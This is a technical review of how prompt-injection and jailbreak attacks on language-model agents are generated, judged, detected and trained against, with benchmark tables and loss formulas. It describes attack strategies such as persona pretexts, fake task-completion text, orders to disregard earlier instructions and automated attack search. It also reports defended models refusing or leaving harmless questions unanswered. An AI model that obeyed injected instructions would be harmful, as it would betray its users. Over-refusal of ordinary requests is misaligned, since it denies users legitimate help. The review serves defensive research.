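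The filter also changed the mix of subjects. High-risk advice, which covers medical, legal, financial and technical matters, grew from 8% of the original intents to 25% of the final conversations, while fraud fell from 20% to 9%. Song and colleagues attribute the larger changes to how difficult each category is to attack. Having more examples where models are weak may be useful for training, but in a benchmark, the average then gives most weight to the subjects on which attacks succeed most easily.

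Some of the growth in high-risk advice may come from how the judges score answers. When two of them assessed one model's answers, their agreement was 91% for financial theft but only 22% for unlicensed legal or governance advice. It is often unclear whether a general answer to a legal question is harmful, so a strict judge can count an ordinary reply as a successful attack.

### Mistakes by the judges

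X-Teaming relies heavily on its verifier, GPT-4o, which steers each attack and determines when it has succeeded. Rahman and colleagues compared GPT-4o's verdicts with those of two other judges and found 84.5% agreement with the HarmBench classifier and 69.1% with Llama Guard 3. They consider GPT-4o reliable enough because earlier tests had found that the HarmBench classifier agreed with people 93.2% of the time.

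The 84.5% agreement between judges is weaker evidence when most attacks succeed, because two judges that each flagged 85% of replies at random would agree 74.5% of the time. The figure also doesn't show which judge was stricter. If GPT-4o had wrongly counted a success in every disagreement, X-Teaming's average success rate would fall by about 15 points.

Many of the disagreements are probably false successes, because X-Teaming, like Best-of-N, keeps trying until its judge labels an attempt a success. In XGuard-Train, a false success replaces a harmless answer with a refusal, which trains a model to refuse something it should answer.

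A GPT-4o judge sometimes counts fewer successful attacks than people do. Ren and colleagues had ten people label each reply in a sample of ActorAttack's conversations with GPT-4o and took the majority view. The people counted 88% of the replies as successes, compared with 82% for the GPT-4o judge, 60% for Llama Guard 2 and 94% for OpenAI's moderation tool. The human and GPT-4o totals are encouragingly close, though two judges can reach similar totals while disagreeing about individual replies.

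MultiBreak shows that a judge's accuracy varies with the model whose replies it grades. The GPT-based judge agreed with people on 91.3% of the sampled replies from GPT-4.1 mini, but on only 13.4% of those from the small DeepSeek model. Llama Guard agreed with people on 77.2% of the DeepSeek replies, but it flagged 60% of the ones that people considered harmless. Its total agreement could be this high because most of the sampled replies were harmful. Using two judges as a filter helps only where their mistakes differ.

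### Measuring how varied the attacks are

Thousands of near-copies would make a large but poor dataset, so researchers also measure diversity. The usual method turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model calculates so that texts with similar content get similar lists. If $\phi(x_i)$ is the embedding of text $x_i$, the diversity of $n$ texts is

$$D=1-\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{\phi(x_i)\cdot\phi(x_j)}{\lVert\phi(x_i)\rVert\,\lVert\phi(x_j)\rVert}.$$

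The fraction inside the sum is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Identical texts therefore have a diversity of 0, and the score rises as the texts become less alike.

Ren and colleagues used this measure to compare repeated attacks on the same goal. ActorAttack scored between 0.32 and 0.36, depending on the target, and Crescendo scored between 0.22 and 0.25. Rahman and colleagues then reported 0.702 for X-Teaming's plans and 0.278 for ActorAttack's.

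But that last comparison embeds different kinds of text for the two methods. For X-Teaming, it uses the attacker's supposed identity, situation and approach. For ActorAttack, it uses the name of an actor and its relation to the harmful goal. Plans that include an invented person and situation have more room to differ, regardless of how much the resulting attacks differ. Comparing the attackers' actual messages is fairer, and the gap there was smaller, at 0.466 for X-Teaming and 0.288 for ActorAttack. That comparison used three successful messages for each of 40 harmful goals.

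Embeddings can also miss similarities in how attacks work. Ten of X-Teaming's plans for one fraud-related goal had an average diversity of 0.82. In the plans that Rahman and colleagues highlight, the attacker pretends to be a technology journalist, a psychologist, a drama teacher or an ethical hacker. These occupations have little vocabulary in common, but each gives the attacker an innocent professional reason for a harmful request. A model that learned to check whether the reason justified the request might resist all four. Two attacks that work differently could also have similar embeddings because they concern the same subject.

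Song and colleagues measure something else, namely how evenly the conversations are spread over $K=26$ subjects. If a share $p_i$ of the conversations falls under subject $i$, their score is

$$D_{\text{subjects}}=-\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_i\log p_i.$$

MultiBreak scores 0.94 for subject diversity, on a scale where 0 means every conversation concerns the same subject and 1 means all subjects are equally common. Four earlier datasets score between 0.68 and 0.84.

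Song and colleagues also sorted the conversations into seven attack strategies. Gradual escalation accounts for 56%, and role-play or invented scenes for another 36%. Only 34 conversations rely on disguised or encoded text, and 27 on faulty logic. The same formula gives about 0.51 for the seven strategies, so MultiBreak covers a wide range of harmful subjects, but most of its conversations use one of two strategies.

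## What it means for a trained defence to generalise

Developers train detectors and models on collections of known attacks, but attackers can send attacks that aren't in them. A defence generalises if it still works on attacks and harmless text that differ from its training data. It may cope with one kind of difference and fail on another.

### Five gaps

Suppose a developer trains a detector for an agent that reads email and pays bills. Every attack in the training data is an email telling the agent to ignore the user and forward the user's bank statements. The table shows five ways a later attack could differ, from narrow to wide, and what researchers must keep out of the training data to test for each.

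| Gap | The later attack | What to hold out |
|---|---|---|
| New wording | An email gives the same order in other words or another language | Some wordings of the strategy |
| New strategy | An email gives no such order, but presents the statements as paperwork the plumber needs before payment | Every example of that strategy, from every source |
| New tasks and tools | The order to disregard the user is in a code comment, and the agent is fixing software from a command line | Whole environments, with their tasks, tools and document formats |
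| An attacker who adapts | The attacker sends an email, sees whether the statements arrive and revises the text | No fixed set will do: researchers must search for attacks on the finished detector |
| A different kind of attack | The user tries to talk the model into giving a harmful answer | All jailbreaks, if the training attacks are injections, or the reverse |

The usual test holds out a random share of the data, so it includes near-copies of the training attacks and the detector may not have to generalise. Even a test of new wording can be narrower than it looks. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) found that one released set of jailbreaks used the same harmful request throughout and varied mainly the string of characters attached to it. The researchers built a replacement with 850 different requests.

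Researchers also need to test detectors on unfamiliar harmless text. A detector that flagged everything new would get a perfect score on a test containing only new attacks.

### How four detectors are trained

Meta's PromptGuard is a small classifier that checks text for injections and jailbreaks and labels it safe or unsafe. Meta trained it on labelled examples but, according to *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024), didn't release them. Meta's own tests used text from outside the training set. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) reports that the first version caught 97.5% of unseen jailbreaks, with false alarms on 3.9% of harmless prompts. It caught 71.4% of indirect injections, with a 1% false-alarm rate. *LlamaFirewall* (2025) describes a test set for the second version, made up of unfamiliar English jailbreaks and machine translations of them into eight languages. The translations keep each attack's strategy,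 so they test whether the classifier recognises it in new wording.

PIGuard is a classifier of similar size, which Li and Liu first released as InjecGuard. They combined 20 public datasets to train it. Attacks in some formats, such as spreadsheets, were rare, so they had GPT-4o mini write 435 examples in 17 formats. This brought the training set to 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections. After a first round of training, Li and Liu gave the classifier every entry in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single word can't be an attack, so any word it flagged revealed a bias. They then had GPT-4o mini write 1,000 harmless texts using those words, added these to the training set, and retrained the classifier from scratch.

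DataFilter doesn't label text. It rewrites the text with the injection removed. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, started with 19,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions, each paired with a text to work on. They inserted an instruction from one example into the text of another, using three strategies: a bare instruction, an order to disregard earlier instructions, and a fake answer that makes the user's task look finished. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to reproduce the original text. If $u$ is the user's instruction and $x$ the altered text, training minimises

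$$-\log p(x_{\text{clean}}\mid u,x),$$

which makes the clean text more probable. Because the filter sees the user's instruction, it can in principle keep commands that belong to the task, such as the items on a to-do list.

DataSentinel uses a model that is deliberately easy to hijack. The software asks this model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has probably distracted it, so DataSentinel reports an injection. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, train the model against a simulated attacker:

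$$\min_g\left[\mathbb{E}\max_{x_c}\big(-\ell(k,g(x_c))-\alpha\,\ell(y_e,f(x_c))\big)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}\,\ell(k,g(x_t))\right].$$

Here $g$ is the detecting model, $f$ is the model it protects, $k$ is the key, $x_c$ is attacked text and $x_t$ is clean text. The loss $\ell$ is small when a model produces the desired output, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. A simulated attacker uses GCG to search for text that lets $g$ repeat the key while making $f$ produce the attacker's output $y_e$. Training then changes $g$ so that it fails to repeat the key on attacked text but still repeats it on clean text. The two steps alternate.

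### The same detectors in front of an agent

Liu and colleagues tested DataSentinel on seven language tasks, including spam detection, grammar correction and summarising. It raised almost no false alarms and missed at most 7% of existing attacks, including some generated by an optimiser. It also remained effective against adaptive attacks unless the attacker's task was the same type as the user's.

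Wang, Chen and colleagues then put three of the detectors in front of a GPT-4o agent from 2024. These are the attack success rates:

| Detector | InjecAgent, plain instruction | InjecAgent, with an order to disregard earlier instructions | AgentDojo, "important message" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 38.6% | 42.2% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 33.8% | 0.1% | 25.9% |
| DataSentinel | 34.8% | 37.0% | 36.7% |
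| DataFilter | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

DataSentinel handled an adaptive attacker on its own tasks but had little effect on fixed attacks against an agent. A larger difference between training and test conditions isn't always harder for a defence to handle, so success on one kind of difference doesn't remove the need to test another.

PromptGuard 2 stopped nearly every InjecAgent attack that included an order to disregard earlier instructions. Almost all of the same attacks worked without that order, so the detector evidently relied on it and largely missed the attacker's request.

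DataFilter did much better. It worked on both agent benchmarks even though its training contained no tool calls, and Wang, Chen and colleagues also tested it on held-out wordings. This is good evidence that it can generalise to new wording, tasks and tools. However, they didn't test attacks optimised against the filter, and *AutoDojo* found that fixed attacks often make defences look much stronger than they are.

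### False alarms on harmless text

Li and Liu built a test called NotInject from harmless sentences that contain words common in injections, such as "Can I ignore this warning in my code?" They compared word frequencies in attacks and ordinary prompts, and had GPT-4o mini and three people with security expertise pick out the words typical of attacks. GPT-4o mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences, a third each with one, two and three of these words, and people checked the results.

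| Detector | False alarms, ordinary text | False alarms, NotInject | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard, first version | 73.2% | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 94.7% | 91.5% |
| ProtectAI | 13.8% | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 12.4% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 0.3% | 28.3% |
| PIGuard | 14.3% | 12.7% | 77.4% |

PromptGuard's false-alarm rate of 73.2% is far above the 3.9% that Meta reported. The two tests used different harmless text and may have used different thresholds for raising an alarm, so a false-alarm rate measured in one setting is weak evidence of the rate in another.

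Training on more attacks can make a detector raise more false alarms. Adding the 435 attacks in new formats to PIGuard's training data raised the share of attacks it caught from 70.2% to 76.0%, but also raised false alarms on NotInject from 24.8% to 35.7%. Retraining with the 1,000 harmless texts cut false alarms to 12.7% and slightly improved detection. GPT-4o mini wrote both those texts and NotInject, using much the same method. The improvement therefore shows that PIGuard can handle new sentences of a familiar type, but it is weaker evidence of how PIGuard would handle the harmless emails and web pages an agent would read.

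False alarms on NotInject have since become much rarer. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the guard model LLaDA-Guard raised none, and Qwen3Guard flagged 3.5% of the sentences with three typical attack words. But a detector that misses injections can also score well on NotInject, as Llama Guard 3 did, so the false-alarm rate should be reported with a detection rate.

### Three possible shortcuts

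Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, argue that false alarms come from shortcuts in the training data. Let $z$ be a text's label, attack or harmless, and $\phi(x)$ a surface feature of text $x$, such as a certain word. They expect a shortcut when

$$I(\phi(x);z)\gg I(\text{intent}(x);z),$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much one thing reveals about another. Taken literally this can't happen if the labels are correct, because intent then determines the label. But the argument needs only a surface feature that predicts the label nearly as well as intent does and is easier to learn.

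The tests covered three shortcuts that a trained defence might learn: treating later parts of a prompt as suspicious, reacting to typical attack words, and handling unfamiliar topics badly. All the test material was harmless. The defences tested were five detectors and two methods, StruQ and SecAlign, that fine-tune the model itself to ignore injected instructions.

For the position test, they put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt and asked the model to answer both. The table gives the share of questions without a usable answer on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test:

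| Model and defence | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, none | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3, StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3, SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral, none | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral, StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral, SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

The Llama results don't isolate the effect of position, because the prompt put the second question in a field for data, where these defences train a model to ignore instructions. The Mistral results are stronger evidence because that prompt put both questions in the same field. Li, Yu and colleagues count every missing answer as a refusal, though some models may have just stopped after the first question. When a prompt contained five questions, the response rate of Mistral with StruQ dropped sharply from the second question onwards, while the original model kept answering.

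The word test compared false alarms on ordinary prompts with false alarms on the 113 NotInject sentences that each contain three typical attack words. Those sentences were then tested again with the attack words removed.

| Detector | Ordinary prompts | Attack words included | Attack words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
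| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The last two columns give the fairer comparison because only the attack words change between them. Those words add 30 percentage points to ProtectAI's false alarm rate but only one point to that of Deepset, which flags most text anyway. The paper's abstract reports that a single word can raise false refusals by up to 50%. That figure appears to come from Lakera Guard's rise from 9.1% to 58.5%, which is a comparison between different texts and involves three words.

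Lakera Guard's 58.5% also conflicts with Li and Liu's results. They recorded about 42 false alarms across all 339 sentences. Even if all of them had come from these 113 sentences, the false-alarm rate would be only 37%. The two studies may have tested different versions or settings of this commercial product.

The evidence on topics is the weakest. Li, Yu and colleagues report that average accuracy on three exam benchmarks fell from 31.6% to 22.4% for Llama with SecAlign, and from 23.3% to 10.1% for Mistral, but they did not compare these results with familiar topics. All but one of these averages match the accuracies from the position test, where each prompt held two questions, so much of the drop probably reflects unanswered second questions. When the question came first, Llama with SecAlign did slightly better than the original model on GPQA, a hard science test, but 13 points worse on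 MMLU.

Their results therefore support the first two shortcuts, more strongly for some defences than for others, but don't establish the third. They suggest training on harmless examples that look like attacks, much as PIGuard does.

### Holding out whole datasets

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested whether detectors learn to recognise datasets instead of attacks. He combined 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text, about 105,000 examples, and used them to train probes, which here are simple classifiers that read the numbers a language model computes internally. He then retrained each probe once per dataset, leaving that dataset out of training and testing the probe on it.

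The main measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless text. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.996 with the usual random split and 0.912 with whole datasets held out, so the share of pairs in which the harmless text scored higher rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four models, the AUC fell by 8 to 16.5 points.

Six of the datasets contained only attacks and five only harmless text, so recognising a text's source was often enough to label it correctly. A separate classifier identified the source dataset 96.6% of the time. Even on datasets that contained both attacks and harmless text, accuracy fell by 12.5 points. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none came close to closing the gap.

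Results for a single held-out dataset were also unpredictable. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of InjecAgent's attacks without having trained on them, while a probe on Qwen 3.5 2B caught none.

Fomin ran existing detectors on the same material. PromptGuard 2 caught 37% of indirect injections and flagged 0.4% of harmless text. ProtectAI caught about 8% and flagged 4.2% of harmless text. Deepset caught nearly all attacks but flagged 82% of harmless text. His own probe, at a strict threshold, caught 53% of indirect injections and flagged 3.7% of harmless text.

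Llama Guard provides some evidence about whether a defence trained for one kind of attack works against another. Meta trained it to recognise harmful content, and it caught 97% of plainly harmful requests but only 27% of indirect injections. An injected request to forward a document may contain nothing harmful in itself, so a detector of harmful content can miss it.

A held-out dataset can differ from the training data in wording, strategy, tasks and format all at once, so Fomin's test can't show which change caused a failure. The test also uses fixed attacks, and Fomin warns that it doesn't measure resistance to attackers who adapt.

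Detectors can sometimes catch kinds of attack they weren't trained on. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) held out each of four attack families in turn. Its detector caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks on average, with no false alarms. But the attacks in all four families have the same goal, which is to make a model reveal its hidden instructions. Detecting injected instructions with any goal is a much broader problem.

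### Simple defences in multi-step tasks

Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, took six defences from earlier work, much of which used single-step tests, and ran them on AgentDojo's banking tasks. They used nine open models and four types of attack, with 144 cases each. The defences were a warning, repeating the user's request, paraphrasing, marking outside text as data, a keyword filter and a language-model judge. None is a trained detector, so the study tests whether these ideas carry over to agents' work but doesn't show what a detector learns from its data.

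| Model | No defence | Range with the six defences |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 97.4% | 98.4–100% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 81.9% | 83.0–88.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 99.7% | 99.1–99.8% |

These are hijack rates, the share of runs in which the agent called the tool the attacker wanted. No defence helped noticeably, and all six slightly raised the rate for both Qwen models. Zhu, Dong and colleagues suggest that the added text distracts the agent.

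The high rates may come partly from the scoring. In a banking task, the user and the attacker often need the same payment tool, so checking only which tool was used can count a proper payment as a successful attack. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) scored the same runs in two ways. The attack success rate was 21.7% when any use of the attacker's tool counted, and 1.2% when the details of the call also had to match. Rates close to 100% without a defence also make it hard to tell whether a defence increases them.

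Multi-step work alone doesn't explain the failures. In Wang, Chen and colleagues' tests, repeating the user's request cut GPT-4o's attack success rate across AgentDojo from 42.2% to 21.8%. They used a stronger model and scored attacks by the malicious call itself, and either difference could have affected the result.

Zhu, Dong and colleagues recommend probes instead. On Qwen 3 14B, a probe that read the model's internal state as it received a tool's output caught 97% of hijacked runs and raised false alarms on 5% of the others. But they split the runs at random, so the same 16 user tasks and nine attacker goals could appear in both training and testing. Fomin's results suggest that the detection rate would fall on unfamiliar data.

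### A detector as one layer among several

Defenders of detectors reply that a detector only has to make attacks harder, and other defences can deal with what gets through. This is reasonable, but the benefit depends on how easily attackers can get round the detector. With PromptGuard 2, an InjecAgent attacker could leave out the order to disregard earlier instructions. The more successful of the two versions of the attack then worked 33.8% of the time, compared with 38.6% without a detector. PIGuard was a more substantial obstacle, roughly halving the success of AutoDojo's adaptive attacks.

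The benefit also depends on whether the layers fail on the same attacks. Suppose a detector misses 30% of attacks and the agent obeys 10% of all attacks. If these failures are independent, 3% of attacks succeed. The figure will be higher if text that looks like an ordinary invoice both gets past the detector and gets the agent to obey. It can also be lower, because text written to evade a detector may steer the agent less well.

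The chance of a false alarm grows over a long task, just as an attacker's chance of success grows over repeated attempts. If errors are independent, at the rates in Fomin's tests, an agent that reads 20 harmless texts has about an 8% chance of at least one false alarm with PromptGuard 2 and 58% with ProtectAI's detector. If every alarm stops the agent, ProtectAI's detector would make long tasks nearly impossible. Removing only the flagged sentence does less damage, though the agent may still lose information it needs.

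A detector is therefore most useful when it rarely raises false alarms and the next layer relies on different signs. ROPE would work well as that next layer, since it checks where an account number came from, not how the text around it is worded.

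## Training agents to ignore injected instructions

Developers can train the agent's model to continue the user's task when the text it reads contains hostile instructions, rather than rely on a detector. This requires attacks to train on and a way to show the model what it should have done. Early methods made simple attacks by cutting and pasting, while newer ones use programs that search for attacks that work.

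### Imitating the clean answer

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet et al., 2024) separates the instruction and the data into two fields in the prompt. Special markers open each field, and a filter deletes any copies of them from the data so that an attacker can't forge the start of a new instruction. The model still has to learn to follow only the instructions in the instruction field.

The training data came from Alpaca, a public set of instructions that DataFilter also uses. Half of the examples were left unchanged. In the other half, each example that had data was given an extra instruction taken from another example. Some of these had a fake answer before the extra instruction, to make the user's task look finished.

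Suppose the user asks for the main ingredient of a recipe, and the recipe ends with a question about the capital of Peru. The right answer is "lentils", and the hijacked answer is "Lima". If $x$ is the prompt with the injection and $y_u$ is the answer to the user, training minimises

$$-\log p(y_u\mid x),$$

which makes "lentils" more probable. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on unusual examples.

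On Llama 7B, a small model from 2023, StruQ stopped nearly all handwritten attacks but fewer of those found by search. After training, TAP, in which language models write and refine the attack, still succeeded 9% of the time, and GCG, which uses the model's weights, succeeded 58% of the time. Both had succeeded 97% of the time before training. Chen and colleagues noticed that 68% of TAP's injections against the trained models were closely related to the user's request. The borrowed instructions in the training data were unrelated to the user's request.

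### Preferring the user's answer to the hijacked one

StruQ's objective never mentions "Lima". Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, argue that this is a weakness, because a model can write an astronomical number of different texts. Making one of them more probable does little to make another particular one less so. They therefore trained on pairs of answers, with a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). If $y_a$ is the hijacked answer, training minimises

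$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_u\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_u\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_a\mid x)}\right).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$, set to 0.1, controls how far the model may move from the copy. At the start, both fractions are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of "lentils" and cuts the probability of "Lima" to a tenth, the loss falls to 0.55.

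Making the pairs takes no human effort, since the hijacked answer is just the correct answer to the borrowed instruction. On Llama 3 8B, the strongest optimised attack succeeded 97% of the time without a defence, 45% with StruQ and 8% with SecAlign. But these 2024 tests were narrow, because every attack tried to make the model print the same short phrase, and the injection always came at the end of the data, as it had in training.

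*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applied SecAlign to the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, and the share of AgentDojo's user tasks the model completed fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. The model had learned to ignore whichever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, that is the user's request, which follows the instructions in the system prompt. When a user asked a model with this fault to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent, it returned an empty reply.

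Meta-SecAlign makes two changes. It puts about half of the injections at the start of the data, and it uses the model's own answers as training targets instead of answers from an older model. The table shows how much each choice mattered for the 70B model:

| Source of the training answers | Place of the injection | Clean utility, AgentDojo | ASR, InjecAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 59.8% | 53.8% |
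| The model itself | End only | 15.5% | 0% |
| The model itself | Start or end | 84.5% | 0.5% |
| An old GPT-3.5 model | Start or end | 15.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5 | Start or end | 57.7% | 28.5% |

GPT-5 writes better answers than Llama, but its answers made worse training data. Chen and colleagues think that training a model on another model's answers pushes it towards the other model's style, which interferes with learning to ignore injected instructions.

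The rise in utility from 59.8% to 84.5% is specific to this model, which had tended to repeat tool calls or make none. Elsewhere, Meta-SecAlign roughly preserved utility or reduced it. On Llama 3.1 8B, He and colleagues found that it cut the number of completed AgentDojo tasks from 39 to 29 out of 97. In the MetaPI tests, the same small model often failed before it reached the hostile text.

Meta-SecAlign is also vulnerable to attackers who search for injections that work. GCG succeeded against the 70B version 47.1% of the time. *PISmith* (2026) introduced an attack generator trained with reinforcement learning. Its first attempt against the 8B version succeeded 87% of the time, averaged over 13 benchmarks. After training on more varied tasks, the generator succeeded 99% of the time.

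### Ranking instructions by their source

StruQ and SecAlign divide text into instructions and data. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank instructions by source, with the system prompt first, then the user, then tool results, much like the ranking in the Model Spec. A lower-ranked instruction may still be acceptable. For example, if the system prompt tells the model to act as a car salesman and the user asks for replies in Spanish, the model should comply.

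The acceptable examples come from splitting up requests. A request for a 20-line poem in Spanish, for instance, becomes three instructions at different ranks, and the target is the answer to the whole request. When instructions conflict, the target is the answer the model would have given without seeing the lower-ranked one. Where no such answer makes sense, the target is a refusal.

Wallace and colleagues simplified the rule for web pages and other tool results by treating every instruction in them as hostile. This suits AgentDojo better than AgentDyn, whose tasks require the agent to follow some of these instructions. The trained model complied with ordinary requests about as often as before, but it refused more of the harmless requests written to look like attacks.

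*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and penalises violations of higher-ranked instructions more heavily. Like any such ranking, this one resolves only direct conflicts between instructions.

OpenAI trained the ranking into its open model gpt-oss-20b, so outsiders can test the result. He and colleagues measured an average ASR of 47.29% across five fixed attacks on AgentDojo.

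### Rewarding a finished task

The methods so far compare the model's words with an answer prepared in advance. An agent's job consists of many steps, and once it departs from the prepared route, the prepared answer is of little use. Reinforcement learning scores what the agent itself did. With $U$ and $A$ again marking whether the agent completed the user task and the injection task, the reward is

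$$r=U(1-A).$$

On tasks without an attack, the reward is just $U$.

The training method in these experiments, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), runs the agent several times on the same case and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. An attempt with reward $r$ has advantage $(r-\mu)/s$, where $\mu$ is the average reward and $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes the agent more likely to repeat choices from attempts with a positive advantage and less likely to repeat choices from attempts with a negative one.

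Suppose the agent pays the plumber and ignores the attacker in two of six attempts. Those two attempts each get an advantage of about 1.4, and the other four each get about −0.7. In one of those four, the agent may have sent the attacker the user's bank statements, while in another it stopped just before the payment. Both get the same penalty, which is the weakness of whole-attempt scoring that He and colleagues warn about.

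### Training on attacks that a program has found

An agent trained on cut-and-paste attacks may still fail against more sophisticated ones, so developers use a program to attack the model, then train the model on the attacks that succeed. By 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI had applied this method to the instruction hierarchy. They used reinforcement learning to train an attacker that planted instructions in search results, rewarding it whenever it confused the model. They then trained the model to give the answer it would have given without the planted text.

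Developers now commonly train agents to ignore injected instructions. He et al. cite Google's 2025 report on defending Gemini and OpenAI's December 2025 post about its browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas. In both cases, the developer used automated attackers to find injections and then hardened the model against them. OpenAI later trained GPT-6 Astra against its attacker GPT-Red. The labs keep most of the training details private, so outsiders can't separate the effect of the training from that of a more capable model or other safeguards.

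*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), an open experiment, separates some of the causes. It changed both the attacks and the objective of Meta-SecAlign. For each training example, a language model proposed eight versions of the injection per round, the model in training answered them, and a judge scored how closely each answer followed the attacker's instructions. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the model trained on the highest-scoring version.

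The change to the objective concerns the frozen copy. In SecAlign's loss, the copy reads the text with the injection, and it often obeys. Since the loss discourages the model from drifting far from the copy, it holds the model near the behaviour that training is meant to remove. SecPO shows the copy the clean text instead, so each fraction in the loss becomes

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x_{\text{clean}})}.$$

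In effect, training then gives more weight to the examples in which the injection had swayed the original model.

Chen and colleagues tested the models with a genetic search, which keeps a varied population of attacks and alters the better ones. The table gives the share of 1,024 text tasks on which the search found a working attack within 800 attempts:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
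| Meta-SecAlign | 89.1% | 93.7% |
| With searched attacks | 29.2% | 60.9% |
| With searched attacks and the new loss | 12.3% | 13.3% |

Qwen was trained on a fixed set of attacks that the search had prepared against Llama, so the fall from 60.9% to 13.3% in its column comes from the training objective alone. Better attacks also helped, but the objective mattered at least as much.

The training examples were all single requests about a piece of text, without any tools. Even so, the genetic search succeeded in 8.8% of 80 AgentDojo cases against the SecPO version of Qwen, compared with 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. Both agents also had the user's request repeated to them. Clean utility on AgentDyn stayed at 71.7%. Many of the attacks that still worked presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's task. On another benchmark, DTaP, the agent also finished the user's work in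 75 of the 140 successful attacks.

### More attacks and a weaker agent

One attacker trained with reinforcement learning can write injections for thousands of cases, and these injections can be used as training data. *PIPETTE*, released by He and colleagues in November 2026, examines whether the attacker that finds the most attacks also provides the best training data.

PISmith and an older attack generator, RL-Hammer, were each trained on the 560 attacked cases in AgentDyn against Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Every injection that worked was saved. PISmith broke 68.75% of the cases at least once and supplied 7,132 attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and supplied 4,282. The two were closer against Llama 3.1 8B, where PISmith supplied 1,783 attacks and RL-Hammer supplied 1,671.

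They then trained each model on each collection, once by reinforcement learning and once by imitating the actions that the original model took on clean text. To test the results, they ran three new attacks on 40 AgentDojo cases. One was ChatInject, a fixed attack that imitates the markers between messages, and the others were TAP and the genetic search. The table shows the highest of the three ASRs:

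| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% (11 of 40) | 47.5% (19 of 40) |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% (6 of 40) | 12.5% (5 of 40) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% (10 of 40) | 27.5% (11 of 40) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 15.0% (6 of 40) | 20.0% (8 of 40) |

PISmith's larger collection left the agent easier to hijack in three of the four settings. Two of those differences were only one or two cases, as was the difference in the fourth setting, where the larger collection helped. The remaining gap, 19 against 11, is large, but if we treat the two sets of results as independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that big roughly 6% to 11% of the time, depending on the statistical test. We can safely conclude that the larger collection didn't reliably help, but the evidence that it did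 harm comes mostly from that one comparison.

Imitation gave lower ASRs than reinforcement learning, but Llama's completion rate on AgentDojo's clean tasks fell from 40.2% before training to about 16% after imitation on either collection. Some of its apparent resistance to injected instructions may therefore come from a reduced ability to complete tasks in general.

Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* advises buyers to ask how many distinct techniques a company tested, not just how many attacks succeeded.

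### A dictionary of strategies

He and colleagues suspect that both generators found a few attack strategies and then reworded them. Suppose an attacker discovers that it can steer the agent by pretending the user's task is already finished. Reusing this strategy on every new case earns it the same reward as inventing another.

Both generators' safeguards against repetition target wording. RL-Hammer can earn a bonus for texts that share few words or have different embeddings, but it collected the bonus by changing capitalisation or adding irrelevant text. PISmith encourages unpredictable word choices, but much less once its attacks start to work.

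PIPETTE tries to measure strategies directly:

1. A language model reads each successful attack and explains, without mentioning the particular task, how each passage redirects the agent. One attack may use several strategies.
2. Another model turns each explanation into an embedding.
3. Software looks for a small dictionary of 32 embeddings that can rebuild all the others, using only a few at a time.
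4. A language model names and describes each entry, and the software merges those that are nearly the same.

If the columns of $X$ are the explanations' embeddings and the columns of $D$ are the dictionary's entries, the third step solves

$$\min_{D,\Gamma}\ \tfrac12\lVert X-D\Gamma\rVert_F^2+\alpha\lVert\Gamma\rVert_{1,1}.$$

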